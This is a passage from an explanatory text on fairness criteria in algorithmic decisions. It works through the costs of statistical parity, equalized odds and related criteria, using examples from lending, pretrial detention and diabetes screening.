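All these theorems also treat the base rates as fixed, though a decision rule can change them. If a bank's policy affects whether people save money or train for better jobs, it affects how many will repay. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* shows that when people respond to a rule in this way, some rules can satisfy both equalized odds and equal PPV, even if the groups face very different costs. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so such a rule must make the groups' base rates equal unless it produces no false positives.

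Biased labels can make fairness criteria appear to conflict when they don't. If two groups reoffend at the same rate but are arrested at different rates, a risk score could satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration when measured against actual reoffending, but it must fail at least one of them when measured against arrest records.

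## What each criterion costs, and who pays

Even when a court or bank can satisfy a criterion, it usually has to give up something else, such as public safety or profit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed why by finding the best rule under each criterion. In their model of pretrial detention, the benefit of a rule is the violent crime it prevents, and each detention counts as a harm equal to c violent crimes. If c is 0.25, detaining four people is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one violent crime. Detaining someone whose risk of violent crime is p therefore adds p − c to the value of the rule, and releasing that person adds nothing.

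### The best rule under each criterion

Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk p is above c and nobody else. The threshold is the same for every group, because p − c depends only on a person's risk.

Statistical parity requires the court to detain the same share of every group. Whatever share it chooses, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members of each group. If one group contains more high-risk people, the risk cut-offs differ, perhaps 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants. The court then releases a Black defendant with a risk of 19% and detains a white defendant with a risk of 11%. Swapping these two decisions would prevent 0.08 more crimes on average with no extra detentions, so parity prevents less crime than the same number of detentions could. The same reasoning applies within each level of a legitimate attribute,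 so conditional statistical parity requires a cut-off for every combination of group and attribute level.

The proof for FPR parity is harder, because the court has to hold constant the number of harmless people it detains, not the total number it detains. Suppose a rule detains 100 members of a group who each have a 20% risk, and releases 200 members who each have a 60% risk. If the court instead releases the 100 and detains the 200, it frees 80 people who would commit no violent crime and jails 80 others who would commit none, so the FPR stays the same. The court now prevents 120 crimes instead of 20. Detaining 100 more people subtracts 100c from the benefit, so the net gain is 100(1 − c), which is positive because c is less than 1. The same kind of swap improves any rule that detains safer people while releasing riskier ones from the same group. The best rule must therefore use a risk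 threshold in each group, and the thresholds that equalize FPRs generally differ between groups.

The proof assumes that risks vary continuously from 0 to 1, so that each required rate has a threshold that produces it. The result also holds if the court must detain a fixed number of people, or if it only has to keep the gap in false positive rates within a tolerance.

The single threshold applies to risk rather than to the score. If a score of 5 indicates a 20% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another, a court that wants to apply the same risk threshold to everyone needs a different score threshold for each group. It may therefore have to use group membership to treat people with the same risk the same way.

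### Objections to group thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that US courts would subject race-specific thresholds to strict scrutiny, the most demanding level of review under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. The moral objection is that such thresholds hold people to different standards because of their group.

One reply is that a single threshold can also hold groups to different standards. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, consider a company that chooses whom to interview by predicting appraisal scores. If biased managers marked every member of group 2 about ten points too low, lowering that group's threshold by ten points would restore a common standard.

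Another reply is that a threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold is

t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a default is six times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold t is 6/7, or about 86%. But a refusal may do more harm to people who have trouble getting loans elsewhere. If this makes wrongful refusals twice as bad for one group, its threshold should be 6/8, or 75%.

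These replies support thresholds that match the size of a bias or a harm, not whatever thresholds happen to produce parity. A program that maximizes accuracy subject to parity uses only the rates, so it may correct too much or too little. Even a good moral reason might not satisfy a US court.

### Two early estimates

Hardt and colleagues estimated what several criteria would cost a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and they compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on people with an 18% chance of defaulting, so a bad loan costs it about 4.6 times what a good one earns. That level of risk corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan terms.

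| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| TPR parity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

The most profitable rule sets a separate threshold for each race because a given score did not indicate exactly the same risk for every race. TPR parity costs the lender less than a quarter as much as statistical parity. Equalized odds costs more than TPR parity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender has to give up that extra accuracy. The lender also lends more cautiously under equalized odds, so good borrowers of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

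Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account because this made the differences between criteria easier to see, so the percentages do not estimate any real bank's losses. At a score of 620, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much each criterion would reduce public safety, using ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. Their race-blind model predicted whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. For each criterion, they found the thresholds that would prevent as much violent crime as possible while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. They chose the thresholds on 70% of the records, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

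| Criterion | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| FPR parity | 14% | 7% |
| Parity given number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Of every 1,000 defendants, the court detains 300. Under statistical parity, 51 of those 300 are people whom a single threshold would release, and the court releases 51 riskier people in their place. This harms future victims of violent crime and the lower-risk people who are detained. A single threshold also does harm, mainly to Black defendants, because it gives them a higher false positive rate.

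These results come from simulated decisions in one county, with arrests used as a proxy for crimes. Unequal policing could distort the estimates, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that it distorts arrests for violent crime less than arrests for minor offences. The model also treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, even when the detainee is a child's only caregiver.

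### Why neither ranking is general

As with credit scores, equalized odds always reduces the decision maker's utility at least as much as TPR parity alone, because every rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies TPR parity. Statistical parity reduces utility the most for credit scores, but in other settings it can reduce utility less than the other criteria or not at all.

Suppose a bank has two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group 1, half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 10% chance. In group 2, half have a 60% chance and half a 40% chance. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule accepts everyone above 50%, which is half of each group, so it satisfies statistical parity without any constraint. The other criteria force the bank to make more mistakes.

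| Best rule under | Mistakes in group 1 | Mistakes in group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Statistical parity | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| TPR parity | 100 | 475 | 575 |
| Equalized odds | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Base rates are equal here, but prediction is more accurate for some groups than for others, so criteria that condition on the label substantially reduce utility. Statistical parity does so in the credit data, where default rates differed widely between groups.

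The loss from conditional statistical parity depends on which attributes count as legitimate. In Broward County, it would have been zero if every input had counted and the same as for statistical parity if none had. The 4% figure comes from counting only prior convictions, grouped into four bands, as legitimate.

### More attributes and blind rules

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the threshold theorem to cases with several group attributes and some tolerance for unequal rates. If the classifier may use the attributes, the best rule still has a fixed threshold for each group. With race and sex each divided into two categories, there are four groups and up to four thresholds. A designer can instead require parity by race and by sex separately, which is weaker because gaps in opposite directions among the four groups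 can cancel out.

They also consider a classifier that may not use group membership. The best threshold then depends on what a person's other data suggest about their group. For statistical parity between two groups of equal size, their formula reduces to

threshold = c + k × [P(A = 1 ∣ X = x) − P(A = 2 ∣ X = x)]

where c is the ordinary threshold and k is large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. Let c be 80% and k be 10 percentage points. An applicant whose data fit only group 1 needs a 90% chance of repaying, and one whose data fit only group 2 needs 70%. An applicant who seems 75% likely to be in group 1 needs 85%.

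Removing race from the inputs does not stop the best rule from favouring one race, because the rule favours people who resemble that race's typical members. A member of group 2 who lives in a mostly group 1 neighbourhood could face a higher threshold than before, and so be made worse off by a policy meant to help group 2.

A different extension, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), allows many kinds of benefit to the decision-maker and many ideas of fairness. The best compromises between benefit and fairness are again group-specific thresholds, which depend on the population and not on how engineers build the classifier. Better training methods can therefore remove avoidable losses but not the trade-off. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate the best achievable trade-off from data, which would help a bank tell avoidable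 losses from unavoidable ones.

Under some fairness criteria, however, the best rule has an upper threshold and prefers people less likely to succeed. Equal PPV can have this effect. Suppose group 2 has 3,000 loan applicants, each with an 88% chance of repaying, while group 1 has 500 applicants with a 99% chance and 500 with an 80% chance. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the bank wants to lend to everyone in group 2, so it needs a PPV of 88% in group 1 too. The most profitable way to do this is to accept all 500 of the riskier applicants in group 1 and refuse 136 of the safer ones.

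### Approaching equalized odds

How much a criterion reduces utility also depends on how strictly it is enforced. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) studied this for equalized odds using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Xu measured utility by how much information the output gives about the true label, and violation of equalized odds by how much it gives about group among people with the same true label. The violation is zero exactly when equalized odds holds.

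Xu proves that, if a designer may choose at random between classifiers, each further reduction in the violation loses at least as much utility as the last. In an experiment with about 45,000 bank records, the loss rose steeply as the violation approached zero, but allowing a very small violation preserved nearly all the utility. This is a good argument for a tolerance, at least for people who think a small gap does little harm. But utility here is measured by mutual information, which does not reflect how much each error costs, so these results do not show how much profit a bank would gain.

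The trade-off is not always inevitable, since a perfect classifier has no violation. According to Xu, the trade-off is inevitable when the other inputs reveal nothing about group among people with the same label, and every group includes people with each label. Under these conditions, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds can do better than the best one that ignores group. The bank in Scenario I meets these conditions, so under equalized odds it can do no better than to ignore the language applicants speak at home.

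### Loans that harm borrowers

The estimates so far treat a loan as a benefit to the person who receives it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, instead ask what happens to borrowers' credit scores afterwards. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score and a default lowers it. If q is the probability of repayment, the expected change is

Δ = gain × q − loss × (1 − q)

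The change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ over everyone in the group who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. Liu and colleagues call a policy actively harmful if the average falls, and relatively harmful if the average ends up lower than it would under a bank that cared only about profit.

Suppose that repaying adds 50 points and defaulting subtracts 100, so a loan helps a borrower on average only if q, the chance of repaying, is above two-thirds. The bank still breaks even at 86%. The disadvantaged group has 1,000 members: 200 with a 90% chance of repaying, 300 with a 75% chance and 500 with a 40% chance. The other group has 20,000 members, of whom 80% have a 90% chance and 20% have a 75% chance. The bank picks the most profitable policy that each criterion allows.

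| Policy | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Change in its average score |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 200 | +7.0 |
| Best for the group's scores | 500 | +10.8 |
| TPR parity | 739 | +1.2 |
| Statistical parity | 800 | −1.3 |

The first 300 extra loans help the group, although the bank loses money on them. Any further loans go to people who will probably default. TPR parity is relatively harmful here, and statistical parity is actively harmful. With other numbers, either criterion can improve the group's average. A profit-seeking bank never lowers that average, because its break-even point is higher than the borrowers'.

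Fairness criteria do better in this model if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. The bank then refuses people whom a loan would help, and parity makes it accept some of them. The argument against parity is therefore strongest when predictions are accurate, and weakest when measurement bias is the reason for wanting parity.

The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. It also treats credit scores as a measure of well-being, though a family might reasonably accept a lower score in return for a car or a course of study. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a good model of later effects could aim directly to improve the group's scores while capping lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes an algorithm that constrains these later effects instead of selection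 or error rates. Both approaches need reliable estimates of how decisions affect people, which most lenders lack.

### Constraints that leave every group worse off

Some constraints harm all groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give the example of diabetes screening, using survey data on 18,000 US patients. They assume that screening is worth the trouble and expense for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Applying that threshold to everyone would mean screening 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients, because diabetes risk is higher among Asian patients.

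Doctors would have to use thresholds of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients to equalize screening rates while screening the same number of people overall. Some Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and some white patients would have a test that was not worth it for them. Equalizing false negative rates has a similar effect. With the single threshold, doctors would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%.

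Ignoring race does not help either. A model based only on age and weight relative to height underestimates the risk for Asian patients, so nearly 14% of them would miss a worthwhile screening. About 9% of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

The example is convincing, but it has two features that many decisions lack: doctors and patients want the same thing, and there are enough tests for everyone. Any threshold other than 1.5% is therefore bad for the group it applies to. A court's interests conflict with those of the defendants. Raising the risk threshold for Black defendants helps those the court would otherwise have jailed, so the result is a transfer from one set of people to another rather than a loss for everyone.

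If a classifier predicts better for group 1, equalized odds can worsen decisions about that group. Philosophers call this "levelling down" if nobody gains. Weerts and colleagues point out that worse decisions about group 1 do not help group 2 in medical diagnosis, but may in hiring. If a company has a fixed number of interviews, overlooking a qualified member of group 1 leaves a place for somebody else.

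Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with only $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible gets 730 more people to court, but only about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides reduces the number of additional people who get to court by 20, to 710. Black residents benefit from this change, and white residents lose out.

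### Costs and benefits that the estimates omit

Defenders of fairness criteria can reply that all these calculations leave out important effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their own measure "immediate utility" because it excludes the long-term effects of a rule. They suggest that lending preferentially to minorities might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth by making up for past underinvestment in their communities.

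Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that a fairer policy can benefit the lender. A lender that gives fairness a little weight makes some loans just below its break-even point. These loans cost it almost nothing at first, because their expected profit is close to zero. If they leave borrowers better able to repay next time than a refusal would, the lender gains later. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a lender that gives fairness too little weight could increase its later profits by giving it more, without becoming less fair.

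The proof covers a policy that aims to help the worse-off group and never reduces lending to either group. If the aim is to close the gap between groups, the lender may also cut lending to the better-off group, and its gains from one group must then exceed its losses from the other. The result does not contradict Liu and colleagues, because it concerns loans near the lender's break-even point, while the harm in their model comes from loans far below that point.

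Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's measured accuracy, the share of its decisions that are right, can also improve because people have become less creditworthy. Suppose a lender makes a loan to someone with a 50% chance of repaying, who defaults and then has only a 10% chance of repaying another loan. The default harms the borrower, but the lender can now refuse that person with little risk of a mistake.

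Long-run effects can therefore count for or against a criterion, so pointing out that an estimate omits them does not show whether including them would raise or lower it. Someone who defends statistical parity in lending by appealing to long-run effects needs evidence that the extra borrowers will do well.

Social effects are even harder to measure. The most accurate diabetes model uses race, but Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage the belief that races are inherently different, and that many minority patients already distrust the health system. If fewer of them saw a doctor as a result, the race-aware model might detect less diabetes than expected from its accuracy. The figures also depend on correctly recording who has diabetes. The survey included blood tests, which help with this. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses would underestimate risk, especially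 for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, and a single threshold would then leave too many of them unscreened.

Some people value a fairness criterion for its own sake. For them, bad results are not a reason to think the criterion mistaken, although they may still be a reason not to apply it in a particular case. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how to allocate the rides to court. Only 19% chose the plan that would keep the most people out of jail. The most common choice was to give Black residents half of the rides, matching their share of the population, and many respondents wanted to give them more.
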